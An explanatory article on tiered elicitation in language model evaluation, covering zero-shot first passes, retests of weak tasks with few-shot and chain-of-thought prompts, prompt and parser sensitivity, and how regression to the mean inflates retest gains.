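# Tiered elicitation in language model evaluation: testing zero-shot first and re-testing only the weak tasks

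## What tiered elicitation is and which prompts it uses

Tiered elicitation is a way of testing language models in two rounds. Evaluators first give a model every task with a plain prompt. They then retest the tasks with low scores using more helpful prompts, which may contain solved examples, a request for step-by-step reasoning, or both. They do this because a model's answers depend heavily on the prompt, so a low score may mean either that the model lacks a skill or that the prompt failed to bring it out.

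Elicitation means work on prompts, settings, tools or training that aims to bring out what a model can do. The two-round procedure has no standard name, and "tiered elicitation" is only a description. Researchers who follow it tend to label it "prompt engineering" or something similar, which makes it hard to search for. Terms in the wider field also vary. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. It uses "capability elicitation" and notes that the US standards agency NIST prefers "performance optimisation". *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,565 papers, lists even "prompt" among the field's poorly understood terms.

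### Items, scores and error

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, called items, with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Many benchmarks sort their items into categories, such as branches of medicine, and evaluators often treat each category as a separate task. Accuracy is the share of items the model gets right. The standard error of an accuracy is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy the model would have on a very large set of similar items. For an accuracy p on n items, it is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)/n.

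Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge*, gave four models 200 items from a weekly quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine, each pairing a clinical image with a short patient history. OpenAI's o4-mini-high answered 188 correctly (94%), and the formula gives a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. It answered 10 of the 11 cardiology items correctly (90.9%), with a standard error of almost 9 points. Evaluators often use category scores to decide which tasks are weak, but these scores are much noisier than the overall score.

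### The procedure in four steps

1. Run every task zero-shot, meaning with a prompt that states the task and gives no solved example. This is the first pass.
2. Pick out the weak tasks by some selection rule. The rule may be a cut-off score, the lowest few categories, or simply every item that the model got wrong.
3. Retest those tasks, and only those, with one-shot or few-shot prompts (one solved example, or several), with a request for reasoning, or with examples that include their reasoning.
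4. Report the result, either as two separate scores or as one merged score in which the retest replaces the first pass on the weak tasks.

Zhou and colleagues followed nearly all of this procedure, treating each quiz question as a task. In the first pass, they told the model to act as an experienced physician and professor and gave it no examples. They then tried two new prompts on the 12 questions that o4-mini-high had answered incorrectly. One required the model to work through five labelled stages, from observation to conclusion, and produced six correct answers. The other included three solved cases from the same quiz, with the official explanations, and produced seven correct answers.

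The researchers reported these corrections separately and left the headline score at 94%. If they had merged the better retest into the total, the score would have been 195 out of 200, or 97.5%. They did not retest the other three models, although two of them scored nearly as high on the first pass, with 184 and 183 correct.

Other researchers choose whole tasks. BIG-Bench Hard, for instance, consists of tasks on which earlier models scored below the average human rater.

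### One question under four prompts

The table shows one arithmetic question as a model would receive it under each type of prompt. The correct answer is 33. Chain of thought (CoT) is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

| Prompt | Text that the model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A library has 40 novels on its shelves. It lends out 15 and buys 8 more. How many are on the shelves now? Answer: |
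| One-shot | A farmer has 12 hens. She sells 5 and buys 9 more. How many hens does she have now? Answer: 16. <br><br>A library has 40 novels on its shelves. It lends out 15 and buys 8 more. How many are on the shelves now? Answer: |
| Zero-shot CoT | A library has 40 novels on its shelves. It lends out 15 and buys 8 more. How many are on the shelves now? Let's think step by step. |
| Few-shot CoT (one example of several) | A farmer has 12 hens. She sells 5 and buys 9 more. How many hens does she have now? Answer: After selling 5 she has 7 hens. Buying 9 more gives her 16. The answer is 16. <br><br>A library has 40 novels on its shelves. It lends out 15 and buys 8 more. How many are on the shelves now? Answer: |

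The library question is the same in every prompt. The one-shot prompt adds the example about the farmer's hens, which shows the model what kind of problem to expect and that the answer should be a bare number, but not how to reach it. The zero-shot CoT prompt has no example, only a sentence inviting the model to reason. The few-shot CoT prompt uses the hens example again but includes its working, so the model has a pattern for both the reasoning and the answer. Some evaluators add the sentence inviting reasoning to this prompt too, as in the templates from *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026).

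A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, but it can otherwise take any form. The physician persona prompt in the NEJM test was zero-shot. So was the prompt in *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, which gave the model each question on its own with no general instructions. The main condition in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* was also zero-shot, and its prompt told models to return a single letter and no explanation. That instruction ruled out a written chain of thought, while the *BrainBench* prompt allowed one.

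### Where the prompts came from

Few-shot prompting became widely known through GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Until then, researchers had usually adapted a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put the examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them, and left the model's parameters unchanged. They treated one-shot prompting as a separate case because people are given some tasks in a similar way, with an instruction and one demonstration. They also tested each task zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% respectively. This design is a uniform protocol, in which every task and every model gets the same set of prompts,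 and it is the natural alternative to tiered elicitation.

Examples that gave only the answer helped little on problems that take several steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote out the reasoning in each example. They composed eight examples by hand and used the same eight on four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. They compared this with ordinary few-shot prompting, so the paper left open how a model would do with no examples.

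Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding one sentence, "Let's think step by step", was often enough to get a model to reason through a problem without solved examples. On MultiArith, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems, the sentence raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7%. The same model reached 33.8% with eight solved examples that gave only answers, and 93.0% when those examples included their reasoning. The method calls the model twice per question. The first call produces the reasoning, and the second feeds that reasoning back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get an answer that a program can score.

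Those models are long out of date, and many current ones are reasoning models, trained to reason at length before answering without being prompted to. Evaluators now keep the extra prompt for models without this training. *QuantumBench* (2025), a benchmark of quantum physics problems, added zero-shot CoT only for ten non-reasoning models, and the German examination study made the same distinction. Both studies selected models for a second prompt, whereas tiered elicitation selects tasks. The older prompts are still standard for base models, which have had general pre-training but have not yet been trained to follow instructions. *No Second Run* (November 2026) lists protocols for such models that range from no examples to eight worked solutions.

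### Why evaluators test in stages

The simplest reason to retest only the weak tasks is cost. With 200 items and the four prompts in the table, using every prompt on every item takes 800 answers. If the model misses 12 items on the first pass and the evaluator retests only those with the other three prompts, the total is 236. The saving in computing time is usually larger than these counts suggest, because prompts that ask for reasoning produce longer answers. *QuantumBench* reports the rise in cost from adding zero-shot CoT. The International Network's guidance lists cost control as one of three principles for designing an evaluation, though it leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

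Tiered elicitation can save money, but it also directs the extra effort to weak tasks because a low score may be wrong. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe nearly the opposite practice at the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), which puts more work into elicitation when early results hint that a model could surpass the previous best. This makes sense for a body that watches for dangerous capabilities, since it most needs to get strong results right.

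Evaluators also want an untuned baseline, because they need a score from before a prompt was improved to show that the improvement helped. A starting prompt already tuned for one model would raise that model's baseline score and hide part of the gain. Zero-shot prompts suit this purpose because nobody has to choose solved examples for them. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) uses only the raw question as its baseline prompt and treats it as a control condition. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* similarly uses its zero-shot results to study shared failures, in order to see how the models performed without guidance.

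A low score can also prompt the objection that the evaluators asked badly. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) concede in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* that when a model does poorly, it can be hard to tell whether the prompt or the model is at fault. Brown and colleagues had already called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, such as a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, where even a person might not know which columns to include. Retesting with a better prompt addresses this objection. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), a benchmark on images from materials science, added few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts after the zero-shot run to see whether they could mitigate the weaknesses it had shown. If the score rises well beyond its margin of error, the objection was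 at least partly right; otherwise, anyone who still blames the prompting has to name another prompt that would have worked.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Performance under a plain prompt is a model's accuracy with one stated, untuned wording. An evaluator can measure it directly, up to the standard error.

The best performance found is the highest accuracy among all the prompts an evaluator tried, so it depends on the length and quality of the prompt list as well as on the model. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored 17.7% with the plain prompt and 93.0% with the best of the four prompt types. If Kojima and colleagues had stopped at solved examples without reasoning, their best figure for the same model would have been 33.8%.

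Latent ability is what the model could do under suitable conditions, whether or not any test has shown it. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* defines elicitation as work to "unlock or enhance" latent abilities after training. Nobody observes latent ability directly. The best score found may be too low, since a better prompt may exist, or too high, through luck or because the prompt revealed too much. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that anyone can reach 100% by putting the correct answer in the prompt.

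A merged score from a tiered test does not fit any of these. The 97.5% that one could compute for o4-mini-high would combine 188 correct answers to a plain prompt with seven to a better, few-shot prompt. That figure overstates plain-prompt performance. It is also not the best performance found on the 200 items, because nobody tried the few-shot prompt on the other 188, and the model might have got some of those wrong with it.

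## What the zero-shot first pass measures

A first-pass score depends on the prompt, the generation settings, and how the answers are read. Even without any tuning, evaluators must choose whether to write "Answer:" or "Reply with one letter", whether to define the answer options, and how much text the model can produce. Any of these choices can lower the score of a model that has the skill being tested, so a task may be retested because of the setup rather than a lack of skill.

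### How much the wording matters

The best-known measurements date from 2024. Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts, such as separators, capitalization and spacing. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, these changes moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5 the largest spread was 56 points, but the median across 53 tasks was 6.4, which is a better guide to what evaluators should expect. Mizrahi and colleagues instead paraphrased the instructions, and ran 20 models on 39 tasks, for more than 6.5 million instances. The paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

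Later studies disagree about how much of this sensitivity remains, partly because they measure different things. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions and leaving the questions unchanged. It scored the multiple-choice answers in two ways. Under the older method, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with a standard deviation of 28 points across prompts. When a second language model compared the written answers with the key, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, so most of the apparent sensitivity had come from the scoring.

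The model's results on individual items can change even when its average is stable. Human annotators in the same study checked 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 prompts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of the questions checked. An evaluator who retests every item the model missed would therefore retest a somewhat different set for each prompt wording.

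Rewording the questions themselves lowers scores more. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models zero-shot on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after a language model had replaced words with synonyms. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points on average. Rearranging the sentences while keeping the words lowered it by only 1.6. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which scored 80.0% on the original questions, lost 9.3 points with the synonyms and 1.8 with the rearranged sentences. But the synonym replacement also changed the answer options. In the paper's example, "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Abraham Maslow's theory, became "Ladder of necessities", which could confuse a psychology student too, so the 1.6-point drop is probably closer to the effect of wording alone.

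The most alarming figures need careful reading because they depend on how many wordings were tried. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on about 20 rewordings of each problem. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the problems as originally written, but only 38.2% under every wording. The share solved under every wording shrinks as wordings are added. A model with an independent 95% chance on each of 20 rewordings would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. For weak models, the share solved under at least one wording grows for the same reason. Mistral-7B solved 9.0% of a set of hard mathematics problems as written, and 46.6% under at least one wording.

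Some newer models are less sensitive to changes in the prompt. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), a study of causal reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved almost identically across eight variations of content and prompt, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed clear prompt effects. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that altered wording hurt Claude Opus 4.5 less when the model reasoned step by step, but it tested no other frontier model this way. With a capable model and a sound scoring method, changing the instructions may shift a benchmark average by only a point or two, and the scoring method is often a bigger concern than the instructions.

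### Correct answers that never reach the score

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* and found several scores that depended very little on cybersecurity ability. SecEval allowed five tokens (word fragments) per answer, but the cloud service hosting GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% from stray letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. Another benchmark cut off the output at the first line break. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 writes its reasoning first, so its output was cut off before it gave an answer. Removing the cutoff and leaving room for the reasoning to finish raised its score by 85.9 points.

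An evaluator would probably notice a frontier model scoring 0.3%, but smaller losses are harder to spot. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching parser, the program that picks out the final answer, found nothing it could read in 0.1% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model's responses on ARC-Challenge and 25.2% on GPQA. GPQA is also the harder test, so a low score there would look natural, and a selection rule based on accuracy would select the task for retesting partly because of the parser. The effect extends beyond one benchmark. In *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which covers 140,000 outputs from four models under five answer formats, much of the difference in accuracy between formats depended on whether a parser could read the answer.

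Evaluators must also decide how to score unreadable answers. On one task in the cybersecurity audit, Google's Gemma-4 produced only two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct. The benchmark's own script excluded the other 998 and reported 100%. Counting them as errors gives 0.2%. Under Berriche and colleagues' standardised set-up, the model scored 70.9%. A tiered test would skip the retest at 100% and run it at 0.2%, but neither score measures what the model knows.

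Refusals pose the same problem. When a model refuses a question about malware, the refusal doesn't show whether it could have answered correctly, but a parser that expects a letter from A to D will mark it wrong. Excluding refusals also distorts the score, which then covers only the questions the model answered. Evaluators can avoid both distortions by reporting refusals as a separate count. If a retest prompt then raises the score, they can check whether the model answered more accurately or only refused less often.

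### Tasks that the prompt under-describes

Sometimes a model answers clearly but loses credit because of the prompt. SecEval's instruction is to "select the correct answers", but some of its questions are worded as if only one answer were correct. On the 927 questions with several correct options, the eight models with readable output gave a single letter between 10% and 33% of the time, which earned no credit under the scoring rule.

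Missing definitions are harder to notice than conflicting instructions. RVL-CDIP is a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from documents that US tobacco companies released through litigation. Models sort the pages into 16 categories, such as letter, budget and presentation, but its creators never published definitions of them. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) report that they reviewed every page over two years and worked out what each category contains. Nobody could infer from the category names that "budget" includes cheques and requests for campaign contributions, or that press releases appear under "presentation" more often than under "news article".

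They then gave four language models the machine-read text of 38,377 test pages with three different zero-shot prompts. The first listed only the category names. The second added definitions fitted to the collection, including its odd cases. The third used generic dictionary definitions, such as an itemised estimate of future income and expense for a budget.

| Model | Names only | Definitions fitted to the collection | Dictionary definitions |
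|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6% | 73.8% | 67.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.6% | 70.6% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.3% | 63.6% | 58.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0% | 54.6% | 55.1% |

The fitted definitions added about six points for Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b. Dictionary definitions added 0.2 points for each model, which is within the margin of error, so longer instructions do not explain the gain. The two models did better because the prompt described how this archive files its documents.

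A second test supports that reading. The researchers ran the same prompts on 1,001 separately collected pages from outside the tobacco archive. With names alone, the four models scored between 78.2% and 87.8%. The fitted definitions raised Maverick's score by half a point and lowered the other three, although only Qwen's loss of 3.8 points was statistically significant on its own.

Suppose an evaluator ran the names-only prompt as a first pass, judged the task weak, and retested it with the fitted definitions. Maverick's gain would be real, but it would not show a hidden skill at reading documents, because the first prompt had left out part of the task. Mistral's score would fall with the definitions added. Unusable answers do not explain that loss. When Larson and Leach removed the 2,771 pages on which Mistral had failed to give a usable category under at least one prompt, its accuracy rose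 by about three points on every prompt, and names alone still worked best.

Some of the missing accuracy comes from labeling errors, which no prompt can fix. About 10.5% of the benchmark's labels are wrong, including almost a third of those for letters. When the researchers left out test pages with wrong or doubtful labels, the four models' names-only scores rose by 4.6 to 5.9 points, about as much as the best definitions had added.

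### Zero-shot no longer means without reasoning

When Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to prompts in 2022, they could assume that the model would otherwise answer more or less directly. That assumption no longer holds, because many chat models write out their working without being asked if the prompt leaves room for it, and reasoning models always do, sometimes in text that the user never sees.

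All three RVL-CDIP prompts required a category name with no explanation. Mistral 7B is not trained to reason at length, so under this instruction it answered immediately. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, and the instruction restricts its final answer but does not stop it from reasoning first. The names-only prompt, on which Mistral 7B scored 57.0% and gpt-oss-20b scored 64.6%, was therefore a different kind of test for each model.

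Small additions to a prompt can also change how much a model reasons. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), asking programming agents to consider several approaches multiplied the amount of reasoning by 3.0 to 6.7, depending on the phrasing. Adding text of the same length without that request barely changed the amount. A first-pass prompt that includes "think carefully" or "consider each option" is therefore a mild request for reasoning, even if the evaluator labels it zero-shot.

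A reader cannot tell from the prompt alone which kind of test took place. The evaluator has to check the outputs, or the provider's count of reasoning tokens, and report whether the model answered directly, reasoned without being asked, or reasoned by design, along with any reasoning effort setting.

### What to record

Published descriptions often leave out details that could change a score. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of their eight benchmarks and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation. Drawing on their recommendations and those in *EvalSafetyGap*, a usable record of a first pass would include:

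- the exact model version, the date, and the service or software that ran it
- the full text sent to the model, including any system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question), chat formatting and label definitions
- the number of wordings tried before this one, and the reason for choosing it
- the sampling settings, token limit, stop sequences and number of runs
- whether the model reasoned, and at what effort setting
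- the parser or judge, the scoring rule, and the treatment of unreadable answers
- separate counts of refusals, cut-off answers and unreadable answers
- the raw outputs

The raw outputs are especially useful in a tiered test because they let an evaluator repair the parser and rescore the same answers without rerunning the model. This should be done before the retest, because a new prompt may change the wording, the answer format and the amount of reasoning at once. If the score then rises, any of the three could be the cause.

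### The case for a plain prompt

Despite these problems, a plain prompt is a sensible place to start. Most people who use a chatbot type a question without adding solved examples, so a zero-shot test is closer to ordinary use than a few-shot one. However, a score measured through the programming interface (API) that developers use is an imperfect guide to what users of the public chat website will see. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API. Adding approximate copies of the websites' hidden system prompts to the API requests did not close the gap. Different model versions may explain part of it, because the researchers could not confirm that exactly the same version was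 answering in both places.

A plain prompt is also easy to repeat, because another team can copy two sentences more reliably than a set of solved examples in the same order. In the chatbot study, repeated runs through the API agreed on whether an answer was correct 96.9% of the time, so little else affected the result once the prompt and model version were fixed.

The best argument for a plain prompt written before the results come in is that it leaves the evaluator much less room to favour a model. Anyone free to revise a prompt can keep going until a favoured model does well, perhaps without meaning to. A plain prompt may still suit one model better than another by accident. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, collects earlier findings that good prompts often fail to transfer between models. In one, agreement between models on which prompts worked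 best was only 0.238 on a scale from 0 to 1. Evaluators can reduce the role of luck by fixing several plain wordings in advance and averaging the scores. Where the scoring is sound, a handful should be enough, because the averages changed little across the 12 prompts that Hua and colleagues tried.

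## How the weak tasks are chosen, and the gains that chance produces

After the first pass, evaluators need a rule for deciding which tasks are weak. Some set a cut-off score, some compare the model with people or with random guessing, and some take the few lowest-scoring tasks. All of these rules select tasks that scored low partly through bad luck. Those tasks tend to score higher on a retest whatever the new prompt contains, so an evaluator who doesn't allow for this will credit the prompt with gains that chance produced.

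### Where to draw the line

Evaluators can easily write down a fixed cut-off, such as 65%, before the first pass, which stops them from moving it later to include a task they would like to improve. But a fixed cut-off ignores how well a model could score by guessing. A score of 60% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, but far better than the 10% expected on questions with ten options. Choosing the five lowest-scoring tasks requires no cut-off, but it always selects five, even if the model is equally good at every task.

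A rule based on chance level handles the yes-or-no questions, and a score near zero is an especially good reason to retest. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) ran most tasks zero-shot, but its models scored close to 0 on NATURAL PLAN, a planning benchmark. It switched to the version with five solved examples because a program has to read the plans and accepts only a strict format. Bad luck can't plausibly explain a score that low, since a model that solves 30% of a task's items on average has less than a one-in-a-million chance of solving one or none out of 50.

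Evaluators must also decide whether to select whole categories or single items. Zhou and colleagues selected single items, the 12 quiz questions that o4-mini-high missed. This puts the effort where the model failed, but each selection then depends on a single answer, which is a very noisy measurement. The model also gets a second attempt at the questions it got wrong without having to repeat the ones it got right.

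One item-level rule avoids this asymmetry. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Science Instruction?* (2026), a benchmark built on videos of school science lessons, retried only outputs that did not fit the required structure, once each and with a reminder of the format. The rule does not use the answer key, so it cannot single out wrong answers for a second attempt.

### BIG-Bench Hard and its successor

The best-known set of tasks chosen for low scores is BIG-Bench Hard, which Suzgun and colleagues published in 2022. They started from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023), Suzgun and colleagues first removed tasks that had more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, or no scores from human raters, along with tasks that used neither multiple-choice nor exact-match scoring. They then removed every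 task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater. That left 23 tasks, such as working out dates and evaluating logical expressions.

Human performance is a more meaningful threshold than a round number because it accounts for how hard each task is. But it also depends on who the raters were and how hard they tried, so the same model score could count as weak against one group of raters and strong against another.

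The first round used BIG-Bench's standard few-shot prompts, whose examples gave only the answers, so it was not zero-shot. For the second round, Suzgun and colleagues wrote three examples per task that included the reasoning. The comparison therefore measures what written reasoning adds to a prompt that already has solved examples, not to a zero-shot prompt.

OpenAI's Codex, which was trained on computer code, was the strongest model with the new prompts. It beat the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks (Synced, 2022). Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did so on 10.

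Chance had less influence here than in most tiered tests. The tasks have roughly 200 to 250 questions each, so the standard error of a score near 50% is a little over three points. More importantly, the researchers tested the same three model families on the 23 tasks with both answer-only and reasoning prompts, so the difference in scores is a fair measure of what the reasoning added. The count of 17 is less informative because it would include any task that Codex could already pass with the answer-only prompt.

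The set is now too easy to separate leading models, which were scoring above 90% by early 2025. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder test of a similar skill. They tried each new task on two reference models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini reasoning model, and kept increasing the difficulty until both scored below 70%. The best general-purpose model they tested scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 44.8%, on an average that penalises uneven results.

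Here too, the researchers selected tasks for low scores, but used the scores of two particular models. Kazemi and colleagues warn that comparing those two with other models on the benchmark may be unfair, since its difficulty is partly based on what the two got wrong. They also found scores below chance. DeepSeek R1 got 1.5% on a task about geometric shapes, where random guessing gives 6.2%. Most such scores came from outputs that ran on until they broke down, leaving no answer to extract.

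### Why low scores rise on their own

Health researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because they often enrol people in a programme when their costs or symptoms are at their worst. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) describes health plan members in three chronic disease groups. The most expensive fifth of each group cost between $20,000 and $27,000 per person in the first year and between $7,000 and $10,000 in the second, although no programme for those diseases was running at the time. Many of these members had had an unusually bad first year. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of scores picked for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again.

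The same reasoning applies to the categories of a benchmark. A category's score on one run has a stable part, which would appear on every run, and a random part, which is new each time. Let m be the average score across categories, y the first-pass score of a selected category, and r the correlation between the categories' scores on two runs with the same prompt. If the random parts are independent and equally large on both runs, r is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the stable part. The best straight-line prediction of the second score is then m + r(y − m), and subtracting the first score gives:

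expected gain = (1 − r)(m − y)

The category scores the same again if r is 1 and returns to the average if r is 0, because in that case its low score was pure luck.

If a benchmark has 20 categories of 50 items, and a model solves every item with probability 0.70, independently on each run, then no category is weaker than any other. But the standard error of a category score is 6.48 points, so on average four or five categories fall below a cut-off of 65% by chance.

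Linden's formula for the average score of a group selected this way uses the height of the normal curve at the cut-off, divided by the area of the tail beyond it. Here that ratio is 1.345, and multiplying it by the standard deviation of 6.48 points gives 8.7 points. The selected categories therefore average 61.3% (an exact count in whole items gives 61.1%). On a second run with the same prompt they average 70%, a gain of 8.7 points due to chance alone.

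The other 15 or 16 categories averaged about 72.5% on the first pass and would fall back to 70% if rerun. A tiered test reruns only the weak categories, so it replaces scores that bad luck lowered but keeps those that good luck raised. This lifts the merged score from 70% to 71.9% with the same model and prompt. Choosing the weak categories by a different rule doesn't help much. The lowest five, for example, would have averaged about 62% on the first pass and gained about eight points on the retest.

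Real categories usually differ in difficulty, which makes the gain from chance smaller. If lasting differences accounted for half of the variance in scores, r would be 0.5, and a category that scored 61.3% would gain about 4.4 points by chance. With the same lasting differences but 500 items per category instead of 50, r would rise to about 0.91 and the gain would fall to 0.8 points.

### Noise that stays and noise that goes

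In the worked example, luck affected only the model's answers, but it can also come from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first kind prediction noise. It arises because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. The second kind, data noise, comes from drawing one set of questions instead of another equally good set.

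Suppose a second model always solves the same 70% of the items that could have appeared in the benchmark and always fails the rest. Its first-pass scores would scatter just as widely, because some categories would happen to receive more of the items it can't solve. The categories below the cut-off would again average 61.3%, but on a retest with the same items and the same prompt, they would score exactly the same. They would return to 70% only if the evaluator drew new items. An evaluator can't distinguish the two models from a single run, even though retesting on the same items would produce a large false gain for only the first.

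A stable score on a retest therefore doesn't prove that a category is weak, because the 50 items used both times may be unusually hard. Evaluators who want to measure the skill, and not just performance on those items, need new questions. They should then expect both kinds of noise to contribute to regression toward the mean.

Making the model more consistent doesn't remove the problem either. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang compared two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at 0.8, and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same. A retest also normally uses a new prompt, and Hua and colleagues found that this can change which items the model gets right even if it is no better overall. A new prompt can therefore produce a chance gain even if the model always answers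 the same prompt the same way.

Grading by a language model also adds noise. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, a judge model graded the same replies to 100 prompts four times and rated 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable, even though its temperature was set to 0, which should have made it as consistent as possible. If an evaluator had taken the replies that failed on the second pass and sent them back to the judge unchanged, some would probably have passed.

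### Retrying only the wrong answers

The false gain can be much larger when the evaluator retests single items instead of whole tasks. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success on every item at every attempt, and the evaluator retries only the failures with an unchanged prompt. The merged score is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 84%, a gain of 24 points without any improvement in the model.

Real test items vary in difficulty, and a given model can't solve many of them however often it tries. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 33.7% of a set of programming problems with one attempt, 42.9% with 32 attempts and 44.2% with 128. If each independent attempt had had a 33.7% chance of success on every problem, the model would have solved practically all of them within 32 attempts.

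The formula for expected gain also covers these cases. A failed item scores 0, so a retry succeeds with probability (1 − r)m, where r is now the correlation between two runs across individual items. The table applies this to a model with 60% accuracy.

| Correlation between runs (r) | Failures corrected by an unchanged prompt | Merged score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 84.0% |
| 0.5 | 30.0% | 72.0% |
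| 0.735 | 15.9% | 66.4% |
| 0.958 | 2.5% | 61.0% |

The middle value follows from a pattern Wang found in many evaluations, in which a model solves most items either nearly always or nearly never. The curve that describes this pattern implies an r of 0.5, whatever the model's accuracy. The two higher values are the lowest and highest correlations that Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found among four small open models, each given 2,000 hard multiple-choice questions ten times. Retrying the failures might therefore add one point or twelve, depending on the model and the test, and an evaluator can't tell which without measuring.

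On the NEJM image test, o4-mini-high missed 12 questions. One of Zhou and colleagues' two new prompts corrected six of them, and the other corrected seven. If r were 0.5, a model with 94% accuracy would correct 47% of its errors on a plain repeat, which would be five or six of the 12. The true figure may be lower, because Wang also found that more accurate models tend to be more consistently right or wrong on each item. Zhou and colleagues reported no plain repeat, so the corrections are weak evidence that either prompt helped.

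In a larger medical study, researchers did re-ask failed questions without improving the prompt. For *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* (Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues, 2023), 33 physicians wrote 180 questions for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. They graded the answers from 1 (completely incorrect) to 6 (completely correct). The average score was 4.4, but 36 answers scored 2 or lower. The researchers asked the chatbot 34 of those questions again 8 to 17 days later, and the average score on them rose from 1.6 to 3.9.

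That is most of the way back to 4.4. If chance were the whole explanation, r would be about 0.18 under the formula, which is very low. OpenAI may have updated the model in the meantime, or the physicians may have graded more generously the second time. Goodman and colleagues did not re-test the same model on the well-answered questions, so their study can't show how many good answers would have become bad.

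### Retesting failures with part of the solution

*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) selects items for a different purpose, to find out where a model's reasoning breaks down. One of its problems asks how much Janet earns if her ducks lay 16 eggs a day and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. A larger model split each problem into steps and solved them. If the tested model got the original question wrong, it received the question again with the first step solved, then with the first two, and so on until only the last step was left unsolved.

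The researchers tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics and date problems. An item counted as solvable with help if any of its versions led to the right answer. The researchers say that the higher score does not mean the model is more capable. They wanted to find the smallest amount of help that worked. On one kind of scheduling problem, IBM's Granite 2B still failed 25% of the items when given every step but the last, while Alibaba's Qwen 7B failed only 5%. Both models had got nearly all of these items wrong without help, so this difference appeared only in the retest.

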